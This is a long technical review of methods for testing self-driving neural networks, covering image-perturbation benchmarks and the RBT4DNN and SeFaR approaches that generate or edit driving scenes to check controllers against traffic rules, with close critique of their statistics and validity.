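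Neither study tested speed, where the relation is harder to defend because careful drivers slow down in bad weather. More recent work therefore uses relations in which the car's behaviour should change. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes the rule that a car should slow down when the weather changes from sunny to rainy. The rule gives the correct direction of the change but not its size. Other methods, such as *AutoMT* (2025), derive the expected behaviour from written traffic rules.

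### A benchmark of 32 image changes

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 types of image change from the literature and kept 32. These include noise, blur, weather filters, distortions, shifts, drawn patterns and changes of colour. They excluded large rotations because even a human couldn't tell how to steer from the rotated image. They also excluded image-translation networks, such as DeepRoad's, because these work only on images that resemble their training data. Each remaining change had up to five levels of intensity, the highest being the strongest at which the researchers could still understand the scene.

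Lambertenghi and colleagues tested two networks. SegFormer, a segmentation network, labelled separate frames from a synthetic dataset, so this was an open-loop test. Its score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by their combined area, and a perfect score is 1. DAVE-2, a convolutional controller for steering and throttle, drove ten roads in closed loop in each of two simulators, Udacity's and one for a small model car called Donkey Car. They trained DAVE-2 separately for each simulator. The table gives averages over the five intensities for some of the changes.

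| Image change | SegFormer, overlap | DAVE-2 in Udacity, roads completed | DAVE-2 in Donkey Car, roads completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Snow filter | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Fog filter | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Swapped or inverted colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |

The snow filter hardly affected the segmentation but stopped DAVE-2 from completing most of its drives in Udacity. Impulse noise did the reverse. A tester therefore can't predict the damage to one network from the damage to another. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of closed-loop driving, because the networks, tasks and images all differed.

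The gap between the two simulators is also large. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute it to the physics, since Udacity's simulator models wheel friction while the Donkey Car simulator moves the car by a simpler rule. Separate training may also have contributed. Either way, a result such as "snow causes 70% of drives to fail" describes one trained network in one simulator.

They then retrained both networks on altered images and tested them in weather from the simulator or the dataset. SegFormer's score rose from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog and from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain. DAVE-2 drove a new set of roads, including some it had failed even in normal conditions. Its success rate rose from 14% to 57% in fog, from 42% to 78% in rain and from 35% to 78% in snow.

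In the largest reported gain, from 5% to 85% under a dark sky, the 5% is probably a misprint for 50%. The same table lists seven failures before retraining, and its other rows match a total of 14 roads.

Retraining helped, but the altered images may not explain all of the improvement. DAVE-2 also improved from 64% to 78% in normal conditions, and SegFormer from 0.66 to 0.72. Besides the image changes, retraining added new scenes, with two extra roads for DAVE-2 and another stretch of street for SegFormer. Retraining control models on the same scenes without the image changes would have shown how much the new scenes contributed. DAVE-2 also drove less smoothly after retraining. On the roads it completed in normal conditions, its sideways jitter rose from 2.3% to 5.2% of the lane width.

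## Generating scenes from a written traffic rule: RBT4DNN

DeepTest and DeepRoad judge a network's steering by comparing it with a reference angle. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a traffic rule as the standard, meaning a rule about what a driver must or must not do in a given situation. It generates images of that situation and checks whether the network's output obeys the rule.

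RBT4DNN stands for requirements-based testing of deep neural networks. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already have to trace their software tests to written requirements. This is harder for a network that receives camera images, because a phrase like "a vehicle in the same lane" can correspond to countless arrangements of pixels, depending on the type of vehicle, the bend of the lane, the wear on the paint and the light. RBT4DNN therefore trains an image generator on labelled examples of what the phrase describes.

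### Turning a law into a requirement

The main example is the rule that the network shall not accelerate if "a vehicle is within 10 meters, in front, and in the same lane". The rule comes from section 46.2-816 of Virginia's traffic code, which forbids following another vehicle too closely. The state's driver's manual measures closeness in time, as a gap of two, three or four seconds.

Mozumder and colleagues deliberately do not copy the law. Their precondition is stricter, because they take 10 metres to be less than the shortest gap the manual allows. Their postcondition is looser, because a driver who is too close ought to fall back, while the requirement only forbids speeding up. The reason is a short piece of logic. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the precondition and postcondition, $L$ the statement that the car is closer than the law allows, and $R$ the statement that the driver responds as the law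 demands. If $P$ implies $L$, and $R$ implies $Q$, then

$$P\land\lnot Q\;\Rightarrow\;L\land\lnot R$$

Any violation of the requirement is then also a violation of the law, so the developer doesn't have to argue about borderline cases. But the requirement misses many unlawful actions. A controller that holds its speed 8 metres behind another car on a highway meets the requirement, and the requirement doesn't apply to one that accelerates 15 metres behind.

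The reasoning doesn't hold at low speed. A car at 18 km/h travels 10 metres in two seconds, so a slower car can be within 10 metres of the one in front and still keep a two-second gap. When a queue moves off from a traffic light, a driver 8 metres behind the next car can lawfully accelerate. Adding a minimum speed to the precondition would fix this, but a single camera image doesn't show how fast the car is moving.

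### Labelling the CARLA images

To train the generator to depict the precondition, Mozumder and colleagues needed images that meet it. They used SGSM, a set of 10,885 images from a forward-facing camera on a simulated car in CARLA's Town 5. Each image is 900 pixels wide and 256 high.

An existing tool converts each image into a scene graph, in which points represent things such as cars, lanes and traffic lights, and links represent the relations between them. One point is the "ego" vehicle, the car that carries the camera. A program follows the links outwards from the ego. For example, if the ego is in lane 1, lane 2 is to the left of lane 1, and car 17 is in lane 2, the program concludes that car 17 is in the lane to the ego's left.

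It expresses these conclusions in glossary terms, a fixed list of phrases that are each true or false of an object in the image. For example, it describes one image as having the ego in the rightmost lane, a car 7 to 10 metres ahead in the same lane, and another car 16 to 25 metres ahead in the lane to the left. Distances come in bands, so "within 10 metres" means under 4 metres, between 4 and 7, or between 7 and 10. The software can now check each image against the precondition and keep those that meet it, including the one above.

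### Fine-tuning Flux

The image generator is Flux, an open model with 12 billion parameters. Flux is a rectified flow model, which learns to move from noise to a picture along a nearly straight path, but a tester uses it the same way as the diffusion models described earlier.

Prompting alone did not get the required scenes from Flux. Mozumder and colleagues added the precondition to several prompts, including one that asked for an image from a camera at the top of a car's windscreen. Even with the best prompt, some cars drove towards the camera, and the vertical viewpoint varied between images. Both faults spoil the test, because an oncoming car in the same lane is a different emergency from a slow car ahead, and a controller trained with a fixed camera may fail just because the camera has moved, as the driver in the SADA experiments did.

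They therefore fine-tuned Flux, which means training it further on a small set of images of the desired kind. Adjusting all 12 billion parameters would be expensive and would need a lot of data. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original parameters as they are and learns a small correction. For a matrix of weights $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the corrected matrix is

$$W'=W+BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is small. Suppose $W$ has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns and $r$ is 16. $W$ then contains 9 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ together contain 96,000, about 1% as many. With so few numbers to learn, LoRA can work with a few hundred images, which matters when a precondition describes a rare situation.

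Each training image's caption consists of the precondition text and a trigger phrase that marks this kind of picture. All images for a given requirement therefore have the same caption, and the LoRA learns whatever they have in common. This includes the position of the car ahead, but also the camera's viewpoint and the look of Town 5. The training doesn't give Flux a measure of distance, so it can only learn how large a car within 10 metres usually appears.

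Each requirement needed its own LoRA, which took an average of 82.5 minutes to train on one NVIDIA A100 processor. In trials with handwritten digits, a single LoRA trained for several requirements produced images that matched the requirements' preconditions less often than separate LoRAs did.

The tuned model then receives the precondition as a prompt, and each new sample of starting noise gives a new scene. There is no seed image to compare with, so the oracle comes entirely from the postcondition, which a tester writes as a check on the network's output. For a generated image $t$ and a network $N$, "shall not accelerate" becomes

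$$N(t)_{\text{accel}}\le 0$$

### The controller and its seven rules

The network under test is a controller based on ResNet34, a convolutional network with 34 layers and shortcuts that add the input of a group of layers to that group's output. Its developers had first trained it to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures, and then to predict steering angles from CARLA images. Mozumder and colleagues added a second output for acceleration and trained it with data from the simulations that had produced their image set. They note that the three best driving systems on CARLA's public leaderboard used a similar architecture, which supports the design, but they did not test this particular controller by having it drive.

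Its mean squared error was 0.010 for steering and 0.331 for acceleration. The square roots give typical errors of about 0.1 and 0.58 in the network's own units, so acceleration is much less accurate than steering. The check uses only the sign of the acceleration output, so the share of failed tests counts an output slightly above zero the same as full throttle.

The seven driving requirements all refer to sections of the Virginia code:

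| Rule | If | The network shall | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close car ahead | a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front, in the same lane | not accelerate | 46.2-816 |
| Red light | a red or yellow light controls the ego's lane | decelerate | 46.2-833 |
| Green light | a green light controls the ego's lane and no vehicle is within 10 metres in front in the same lane | accelerate | 46.2-888 |
| Rightmost lane | the ego is in the rightmost lane and not in an intersection | not steer right | 46.2-802 |
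| Leftmost lane | the ego is in the leftmost lane and not in an intersection | not steer left | 46.2-802 |
| Car on the left | a vehicle is within 7 metres in the lane to the left | not steer left | 46.2-842 |
| Car on the right | a vehicle is within 7 metres in the lane to the right | not steer right | 46.2-842 |

Several of these requirements don't follow the principle that violating the requirement must also violate the law. A car travelling at the speed limit should not accelerate at a green light. On a right-hand bend, a car in the rightmost lane has to steer right to stay on the road. It is difficult to write a precondition that excludes every such exception, and if it misses one, the test can report correct driving as a fault.

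### Do the images show what the rule describes?

Mozumder and colleagues measured this with precondition classifiers. For each glossary term, they trained a separate network, based on the larger ResNet-101, to detect whether the term applies to an image. They then combined the networks' outputs in the same way the precondition combines the terms. The classifiers' average accuracy was 94.5% across all the datasets, which also included digits and faces.

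As a check, the researchers ran the classifiers on CARLA images labeled as meeting the preconditions, and the classifiers agreed with the labels in 94.8% of cases. The researchers also generated ten batches of 100 driving scenes per requirement. The share of these images that matched the preconditions ranged from 65% to 97% and averaged 82.3%.

The lowest figure, for the leftmost-lane rule, may be too low. The researchers looked at four images that the classifiers had rejected for this rule. Three clearly showed the car in the left lane and outside an intersection, and missing lane markings made the fourth hard to judge. But four images are very few, and the check on CARLA images only measures how often the classifiers recognise a scene that meets the precondition, not how often they accept one that doesn't. A classifier that accepted every image would have scored 100%.

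RBT4DNN measures realism with the kernel inception distance (KID). A pretrained image network converts each picture into a list of features, and KID compares the features of the generated set with those of a reference set, here the CARLA images that meet the same precondition. A lower KID means the two sets are more alike. The average KID over the seven driving rules fell from 0.176 with untuned Flux to 0.038 after fine-tuning. KID fell for every rule, and it fell most for the green-light rule, from 0.312 to 0.035.

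For diversity, they compared how often each glossary term applies in the two sets, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$JS(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,KL(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,KL(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions of terms, and $KL(P\,\|\,M)=\sum_i P_i\log(P_i/M_i)$ measures how far $P$ departs from $M$, the average of $P$ and $Q$. Identical distributions score zero. With 1,000 images generated per rule, the mean score over the driving rules was 0.196 for untuned Flux and 0.035 for the tuned models.

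Both measures reward similarity to the CARLA images, so a generator that reproduced its training images would score very well on both. "Diverse" here means that the generated scenes vary about as much as the CARLA scenes in the features the glossary covers, such as the number and position of vehicles. The driving requirements don't mention paint or weather, so this measure of diversity would not show whether every generated car was red.

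### Faults in the network, the picture and the rule

For the fault-finding experiment, Mozumder and colleagues generated 1,000 tests per requirement and repeated this ten times, for a total of 70,000 driving tests. They ran the controller on every image, whether or not it met the precondition.

Two of the four steering rules produced no failures, and the other two had a pass rate of 99.7%. These rates are surprisingly high. By the definition given for "not steer right", the output must be zero or on the permitted side of zero, and a controller with a typical error of 0.1 should often stray slightly to the wrong side on a straight road. A constant pull to one side can't explain the result, because the rules cover both directions. Perhaps the check allowed some tolerance, or the controller often gave exactly zero. The distribution of its steering outputs would show whether either is true, and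 without it the pass rates are weak evidence of good steering.

The three rules on acceleration had many more failures, with pass rates below 90%. The researchers suspected that some of these tests were invalid, so several of them independently examined 30 randomly chosen failures for each rule. They did the same for seven cases from the digit and face experiments. They found all 300 images realistic and disagreed about the precondition in only 1.7% of them.

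From these judgements they estimated a false positive rate:

$$\text{false positive rate}=(1-m)(1-p)$$

Here $m$ is the share of examined failures that meet the precondition, and $p$ is the share of all tests that pass. The rate was below 11.5% in every case, but it is a share of all tests. A developer deciding whether to believe a reported failure needs the share of failures that are false, which is $1-m$.

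These two numbers differ widely for the green-light rule. None of the 30 failures examined met the precondition, because each image showed a vehicle within 10 metres in front, which the rule excludes. The controller was right not to accelerate towards it, and the error was in the generated image. The false positive rate for this rule was 11.3%, which was also its entire failure rate because $m$ was zero. Since all 30 examined failures were false, probably no more than about one in ten of the remaining failures was genuine.

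Mozumder and colleagues suggest that the tuned model had not learned the distance precisely, and point out that even a person would struggle to tell 9.5 metres from 10.5. The prompt's wording may also have contributed. It mentions a vehicle in order to exclude it, and image generators often draw things they are told to leave out.

RBT4DNN removed images with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead from the training set and trained a new LoRA. Only one of 1,000 new tests failed, and that image didn't meet the precondition either. Failures fell partly because the new training set left out difficult scenes that the requirement still covers, such as a green light with a car 20 metres ahead.

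For the red-light rule, most of the examined failures did show a red light for the ego's lane, but it was so far down the road that a driver would not need to brake yet. The researchers propose adding "within 25 metres" to the precondition. The fault lay in the requirement, since the generator had produced scenes that matched it and the controller may have responded correctly. This is still useful to know, because a developer who relied on the rule as written would have spent time retraining a network that was behaving reasonably.

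The rule about a close car ahead is therefore the best candidate for a real fault. Most of its examined failures appeared to meet the precondition, and accelerating towards a car a few metres away is dangerous at almost any speed. But people judged the distances by eye, and some failures may resemble training scenes in which cars were moving off in a queue. The most convincing failures would combine a very close car ahead with an acceleration well above zero, so a tester could sort the results by distance and acceleration.

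In an experiment on photographs of animals, Mozumder and colleagues also separated bad tests from bad networks by comparing the failures of three image classifiers. One requirement was that a network must label an animal with an exoskeleton, antennae and six legs as some kind of insect. The classifiers produced 932 failures in total, of which 36.3% were common to all three. In many of the common failures, the networks had named a flower, and one such picture showed a moth sitting on a daisy, so the answer was defensible. Failures made by only one network were better evidence of a fault in that network. For example, one classifier kept mistaking insects for ticks, which have eight legs.

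The driving experiment had only one controller, so this comparison was not possible. Running several controllers on the same generated scenes would be an easy improvement. If they all brake at a green light when the road ahead is supposed to be clear, the image probably contains a car.

### More scenes from the same town

Fine-tuning Flux on CARLA images makes it easier to attribute a failure to the driving network. The camera position, the direction of traffic, and the look of the roads and cars all match the images the network trained on. A developer therefore can't dismiss the failure by arguing that the network was never meant to handle such an image, which would often be a fair objection with untuned Flux.

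The same choice limits what the tests can discover. All the training images come from one simulated town, and the measures of realism and diversity count any departure from them as a defect. Flux was trained on a vast number of pictures and can draw snow or a tractor, but the LoRA biases its images towards Town 5, and the prompts contain only the precondition. RBT4DNN therefore generates new arrangements of things already in the training images. It could find a controller that brakes for the cars it was trained on but not for a similar car in a slightly different position. It is unlikely to find one that fails because the car ahead is a type CARLA doesn't have.

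CARLA is a strong alternative for testing these seven rules, because a script can set the lanes, traffic lights and distances exactly. The study instead compared RBT4DNN, on handwritten digits, with two methods that vary existing inputs without aiming at a requirement. A more informative comparison would be to collect 1,000 new CARLA images with a car within 10 metres and count how often the controller accelerates. If the generated scenes revealed no failures beyond those found with the CARLA images, there would be no benefit in accepting the extra uncertainty about distance.

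There is more reason to use RBT4DNN when no simulator can produce the scene, provided that someone can label enough real images to train the LoRA. The driving experiment doesn't test this use because its images are simulated, although Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, describe SGSM as a collection of real-world datasets. They also identify a limit that more realistic images would not remove. RBT4DNN has no systematic way to vary features that the requirement leaves open, such as the colour of the car ahead, so a developer can't use it to find out which of them led the controller to accelerate.

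## Changing one attribute at a time: SeFaR

SeFaR (semantic feature-aware robustness testing) starts from a driving scene that the controller handles correctly and changes one feature that the traffic rule doesn't mention, such as the colour of the car ahead. If the controller then breaks the rule, the tester has a clue to the cause. A semantic feature is one that people can name, such as a vehicle's type or the weather. Mozumder and colleagues developed SeFaR as a follow-up to RBT4DNN and tried it on the same controller, with the same traffic rules, image generators and precondition classifiers.

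Other methods also change one feature at a time. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) presents Detect, which does this by adjusting the internal coordinates of an image generator. SeFaR instead sends a written instruction to an image editor, so a tester can request any change they can describe in a sentence.

### A definition of robustness tied to a rule

The simplest definition of robustness is the strict relation from metamorphic testing, $N(x)=N(\Delta(x,f))$, where $N$ is the network, $x$ an image and $\Delta(x,f)$ the image after an edit to feature $f$. Mozumder and colleagues bring the traffic rule into the definition. They write $\phi_x$ for the rule's precondition, $\phi_y$ for its postcondition and $F_\phi$ for the features that are irrelevant to the precondition. A network is robust if

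$$\forall x\in X,\ \forall f\in F_\phi:\ \big(\phi_x(x)\Rightarrow\phi_y(N(x))\big)\Rightarrow\big(\phi_x(\Delta(x,f))\Rightarrow\phi_y(N(\Delta(x,f)))\big)$$

If a network satisfies the rule on an image, it must still satisfy the rule after an edit to any feature that the rule does not constrain. Technically, a network also satisfies a rule that doesn't apply to the image. The experiments avoid this case by starting only from images that meet the precondition and on which the controller responds correctly.

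Suppose the controller's acceleration output is −0.6 behind a red car and −0.2 behind a blue one. The controller fails the simple definition because the outputs differ, but it satisfies SeFaR's because it accelerates towards neither car. Outputs of −0.01 and 0.01 would fail both, although the difference is negligible for a controller whose typical error on acceleration is about 0.58. A failure is more convincing when the output goes far past zero, but Mozumder and colleagues report only whether each output passed.

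SeFaR's failure rates measure how often an edit spoils a correct response, rather than how often the controller is wrong. An image can't be a seed if the controller already accelerates towards the car before the image is edited.

### The tree of features

A tester first lists the features that should make no difference and arranges them in trees, from broad to specific. These are the parts of the trees that matter for the driving controller:

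| Feature | Finer features | How they combine |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in front | type, colour | one or both |
| Type | truck, bus, sedan | at most one |
| Colour | black, green, blue | any number, since a car can have several colours |
| Background | natural, man-made | one or both |

Each list also has a placeholder that SeFaR can later fill with features the tester didn't think of. A tester can combine entries from different branches, for example to request a green truck.

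SeFaR relies on a domain expert to decide whether a feature is irrelevant to the rule, and doesn't check this itself. Mozumder and colleagues give the example of a rule against passing a stopped school bus. Changing the bus into a sedan would make the rule inapplicable, so the tree for that rule can't include vehicle type.

A feature must also be present in every seed. Only the rule about a close car ahead guarantees a vehicle in front, so the researchers edited the vehicle for that rule alone and the background for all seven rules.

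### One round of the search

SeFaR begins each round by editing an image with Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, an open model from Alibaba that alters a picture according to a written instruction. ChatGPT writes the instruction from a template, together with a negative prompt listing changes to avoid. Mozumder and colleagues chose this editor because it ranked among the top three open-source models on a public leaderboard and did better than alternatives such as FluxKontext in their preliminary trials.

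SeFaR then runs the controller on every edited image and keeps those where the output violates the postcondition. By the definition, a failing image must also still meet the precondition, but the algorithm doesn't check this. If an edit breaks the precondition, an invalid test can enter the list of failures.

SeFaR then uses Qwen2.5-VL, also from Alibaba, to compare each failing image with its seed. Qwen2.5-VL is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. SeFaR asks it which of the finer features in the tree have changed, and then asks an open-ended question about any change to the feature under test. The open-ended question lets SeFaR find features that nobody put in the tree.

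The model may describe the same change as "blue" in one answer and "Dark Blue" in another. A language network therefore converts each description into a list of 768 numbers, and descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering algorithm starts with every description in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups. The largest groups become the suspected features.

In the next round, SeFaR can drop features that caused no failures, give low priority to those that caused few, and go deeper into the branches that caused many. It stops when it reaches the ends of the branches or a limit the tester has set.

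### From "vehicle in front" to "green"

For each rule, Mozumder and colleagues edited each of 100 seed images 10 times per feature, which gives 1,000 tests per feature. One run for the rule about a close car ahead shows how the search works.

1. Every seed shows a vehicle within 10 metres in the same lane, and the controller does not accelerate. The editor replaces the vehicle with a different one. In some of the new images the controller accelerates, and the comparison with the seeds finds changes in both colour and type.
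2. The editor returns to the original seeds and changes only the colour, then separately only the type. Among the failures after a change of colour, the clustering finds groups for green, blue and teal. Teal was not in the tree, so SeFaR adds it.
3. The editor returns to the seeds again and makes the vehicle green in all 1,000 tests. The controller accelerates in 397 of them, which is the reported failure rate of 39.7%.

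The third step is essential because a large group of failures does not show that its feature caused them. In one example from the study, the group for blue covered 69% of the image pairs. Blue would also dominate the failures if the editor had chosen it for most of the repainted cars. Tested by itself, blue had a failure rate of 11.3%, far below that of green.

### Failure rates on the driving controller

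| Rule | Feature changed | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Close car ahead: do not accelerate | green vehicle | 39.7% |
| | green truck | 25.5% |
| | blue vehicle | 11.3% |
| | truck | 10.5% |
| Green light: accelerate | whole background | 63.7% |
| | lighting | 19.2% |
| Leftmost lane: do not steer left | whole background | 90.3% |
| | lighting and traffic-light pole | 51.3% |
| | sky light and building | 40.8% |
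| | lighting | 29.1% |
| | traffic-light pole | 26.7% |
| Car on the left: do not steer left | whole background | 85.6% |

With whole-background edits, the pass rates were 36.3% for the green-light rule, 9.7% for the leftmost-lane rule and 14.4% for the rule about a car on the left. These are the most striking numbers in the study, but the result for green vehicles may matter more for safety, because a controller that accelerates towards a car a few metres away may hit it, whereas hesitating at a green light delays the drivers behind.

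The difference between green and blue is too large to be chance. The 1,000 tests come from 100 seeds, and the ten edits of one seed may tend to pass or fail together, so in the worst case the tests are no more informative than 100 independent ones. Even then, the margin of error would be about ±10 percentage points for green and ±6 for blue, and the two ranges would still be far apart. Blue and truck can't be ranked from these figures.

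For the vehicle edits, the failure rate rose as the features became more specific. This is partly because the later rounds of the search concentrate on colours that had already caused failures, whereas replacing the vehicle at random produces many harmless colours.

Mozumder and colleagues conclude that combined changes amplify the controller's weaknesses, but the failure rates give little support for this. If lighting and the traffic-light pole acted independently in the leftmost-lane tests, the controller would fail in $1-(1-0.291)(1-0.267)$, or 48.0%, of cases that combine them. The observed rate is only slightly higher, at 51.3%. For the green truck, the same calculation from the separate rates for green and truck gives 46.0%, but the observed rate is 25.5%. Making the green vehicle a truck seems to help the controller, perhaps because a truck fills more of the image.

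The study also includes two rover experiments. In the first, a detector for an experimental vehicle at NASA's Ames Research Center has to recognise traffic cones and pedestrians on campus paths. The researchers edited the background, including the shadows of trees, and broad edits again caused more failures than most specific ones. In the second, a segmentation network has to find big rocks in greyscale photographs taken by NASA's Mars rovers. Adding a dust storm caused failures in 2.4% of the tests, while adding strong winds or sun glare caused none. Of the three experiments, only this one starts from original photographs, because the other two datasets had too few suitable images.

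### What the 16.3% average leaves out

Mozumder and colleagues report that an average of 16.3% of the tests across all three cases revealed a lack of robustness. They had formed 12 pairs, each combining a rule with a tree of features. In six pairs, edits to the broadest feature caused no failures. Five of those pairs then dropped out of the results, and the sixth, weather on Mars, stayed in only because of its finer features.

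This makes sense for a search, which should focus on where failures occur. But 16.3% is then an average over combinations already known to contain failures, so it overstates how fragile the networks are in general. The overstatement can be large. With whole-background edits, an average of 79.9% of tests failed over the three driving rules that remained in the results, but the average is 34.2% over all seven rules if the other four are counted as zero.

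### How many of the failures are valid?

A failure counts against the controller only if the edited image still meets the precondition. Mozumder and colleagues checked this with the classifiers from RBT4DNN, which accepted an average of 91.3% of the edited driving images. The lowest rates were for the green-light rule (S3 in the study), at 84.3% after whole-background edits, 80.5% after changes to natural features, and 71.4% after changes to tree density.

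They did not report how many images both met the precondition and failed, but a lower limit follows from the two separate rates. For whole-background edits under the green-light rule, 63.7% of the tests failed and 15.7% missed the precondition. In the worst case, every image that missed the precondition is also a failure. Even then,

$$P(\text{valid and failing})\ge 63.7\%-15.7\%=48.0\%$$

If the classifiers are right, at least 480 of the 1,000 images are genuine failures, about three quarters of the 637 reported. The classifiers accepted around 90% of the images for the leftmost-lane rule and the rule about a car on the left, and the corresponding minimums are about 80% and 76% of all tests.

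The same calculation is much less reassuring for some of the vehicle edits. If the classifiers accepted these edits at the average rate for driving images, 8.7% of the tests were invalid. The lower bound on valid failures is then 31.0% of tests for green, but only 2.6% for blue and 1.8% for trucks. Changing a car to a truck could easily create invalid tests, because the editor has to fit a much larger vehicle into the scene without moving it further away.

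The software already had both verdicts for every image, so counting the overlap would replace these limits with exact figures.

### Can the classifiers judge an edited image?

The green-light result would be entirely spurious only if all 637 failing images were invalid. Even if those included all 157 images the classifiers rejected, the classifiers would have to be wrong about at least 480 of the 843 they accepted. An error rate of 57% would be very surprising on ordinary CARLA images, but the classifiers were trained on the streets of one simulated town, so a new background is as far outside their training data as it is outside the controller's.

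The reported accuracy doesn't settle this, because it wasn't measured on edited images. Mozumder and colleagues give an average of 94.5% for the driving classifiers, but in their earlier RBT4DNN study they gave the same number as the average over all their datasets, including digits and faces, and that figure wasn't for edited images either.

The SeFaR researchers also inspected samples of the edited images for the green-light rule. They found that the road and surrounding objects had not changed, and concluded that the classifiers were rejecting valid images. But they mention that the green light is not clearly visible in some of the seeds. In those cases, the rule may never have applied to the scene that the editor preserved. If the controller couldn't see the light but accelerated on the seed, it was probably responding to something else, such as an empty road.

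Some features also overlap with the preconditions. Traffic lights are in the background, so an instruction to change the background could alter the light that the green-light rule depends on. The leftmost-lane rule applies only outside intersections, but one feature that SeFaR discovered for it is a traffic-light pole, which usually marks an intersection. The expert checks the top of each tree for independence before the search begins, but nobody checks the features that the vision-language model adds later.

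In a better check, people who had not seen the controller's output would judge a random sample of failing images for each feature. A similar check revealed the invalid tests for the green-light rule in the RBT4DNN study.

### Seeds from another generator

The driving seeds come from image generators that Mozumder and colleagues fine-tuned for RBT4DNN. Each test image is therefore the work of two generative models, one that produced the scene and another that edited it. CARLA rendered none of the test images, although the first generator was trained on CARLA images.

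The driving images come from CARLA's Town 5, as stated in the study's evaluation, but are wrongly described as real-world data in its introduction. The failure rates therefore do not measure how the controller would behave behind a green car on a real street.

Generated seeds also weaken the guarantee that the starting point is correct. In the RBT4DNN experiment, some images for the green-light rule showed a car within 10 metres, where the road should have been clear. SeFaR keeps a seed only if the controller accelerates, which removes images in which the controller detected such a car and braked. An image in which it failed to detect the car could remain. If a new background then made the car easier to detect and the controller braked, the test would count this correct response as a failure.

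### The missing control edit

An edit can also cause a failure through changes that nobody asked for. *Mitigating Content Shift and Hallucination in GenAI Image Editing via Structural Refinement* (Zhao and Brown, 2026) describes such changes, with examples from Google's editor Nano Banana. The editor may shift or warp the whole picture, distort fine textures, invent objects, or lose detail. A shifted picture is a particular problem for a driving network because it looks as if the camera has moved, and the driver in the SADA experiments was very sensitive to that change.

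SeFaR edits images with version 2511 of Qwen-Image-Edit. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) compares images pixel by pixel before and after an edit and finds that Qwen-Image-Edit tends to alter regions unrelated to the instruction. In some cases the viewpoint changes significantly. *MIRAGE* (2026) also reports that the editor generally follows instructions but often changes too much outside the target region. Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops the editor, lists reduced image drift among the improvements in version 2511, but how much drift remains in street scenes is an open question.

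A control edit would help answer this question. The tester sends the seed through the same editor with an instruction that should change nothing relevant, then checks whether the controller still passes. Mozumder and colleagues report no such test, but researchers who study image editors do use one. *Déjà-VAE* (2026) ran 120 images through the editor FLUX.2 [klein] ten times in a row with no change requested. By the end, the average colour difference was 18.7, on a scale where about 2 is just noticeable.

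SeFaR returns to the original seed in every round and never edits an image that it has already edited, so it should damage the scene less than successive edits would. In *ACEdit* (2026), all the competing methods had visibly damaged the rest of the scene after ten successive object removals.

For the vehicle colours, the most useful control would be to repaint a red car in the same red. The editor would redraw the car, with any side effects that may have, but the colour would stay the same. If the controller failed in 10% of these tests, about 10 percentage points of the 39.7% failure rate for green, or a quarter of those failures, would probably not be due to colour.

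The results for blue provide a rough control. Blue and green cars went through the same editor with similar instructions, so side effects that don't depend on the colour should cause about as many failures for both. Such side effects can therefore explain at most about 11 of the 39.7 percentage points for green. The remaining 28 points must come from something specific to green, but that could still be an editing fault, for example if the editor coloured part of the road more often when it made cars green than when it made them blue.

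The vision-language model is unlikely to detect such faults. SeFaR prompts it to describe changes to the feature under test, so when the editor repaints the car and also moves a lane marking, the description may mention only the car. Comparing the pixels outside the vehicle before and after the edit would take little computation and would show which tests to discard.

### Why whole backgrounds fail far more often than their parts

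Changing the whole background under the leftmost-lane rule caused failures in 90.3% of tests, compared with 29.1% when only the lighting changed. Mozumder and colleagues attribute such differences to the combined effect of many changes. Other possible explanations are that a completely new street is too unlike the town where the controller was trained, or that the editor alters the road more when it repaints most of the image.

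The results for all seven rules suggest something more specific:

| The rule requires the controller to | Rule | Failures after whole-background edits |
|---|---|---|
| not accelerate | close car ahead | none |
| decelerate | red light | none |
| accelerate | green light | 63.7% |
| not steer right | rightmost lane | none |
| not steer right | car on the right | none |
| not steer left | leftmost lane | 90.3% |
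| not steer left | car on the left | 85.6% |

These failures could all come from a controller that tends to slow down and steer slightly left whenever the background is unfamiliar. Such a controller would break the rule that requires acceleration and the two that forbid steering left, but it would satisfy the other four even if it ignored the traffic. If this is the explanation, the lack of failures on those four rules is not evidence of robustness.

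The leftward shift could be small, because the rules set the limit at zero and a car driving straight ahead has a steering output close to zero. Suppose the outputs on the seeds are spread evenly over the permitted side between 0 and 0.05. If a change of lighting moves every output 0.015 to the left, 30% cross the limit. If a new background moves them 0.045 to the left, 90% cross it. These numbers are invented, but they give failure rates close to those observed, and both shifts are less than half of the controller's typical steering error of 0.1.

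The outputs would show whether this happened. A histogram of the steering values before and after the edit would distinguish a slight drift to the left from a sharp turn into the next lane. A constant drift would matter in a moving car, but less if the controller corrected it as soon as the car left the middle of the lane.

A second experiment could separate the effect of the scenery from that of accidental changes to the road. After the edit, the tester would paste the road, vehicles and traffic lights from the seed image back in, so that only the surroundings differ. If the controller still failed as often, the cause would be the new scenery or the visible seams around the pasted parts. If most of the failures disappeared, the editor had probably caused them by altering something on the road.

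### Repainting the car in CARLA

CARLA can check the colour failures without a generative model. A script can place a car 8 metres ahead in the same lane, render the scene, change the car's paint and render it again. The road and the distance stay the same, and the simulator's record shows that the precondition holds in both images.

The tester can't re-render SeFaR's own seeds, because they have no underlying three-dimensional scene, but could render new scenes in Town 5 with the camera position and image size that the controller was trained on. The CARLA version would also need to match the dataset's, because a later release with different lighting would add another change. The dataset's link to the CARLA leaderboard specifies version 0.9.10.1.

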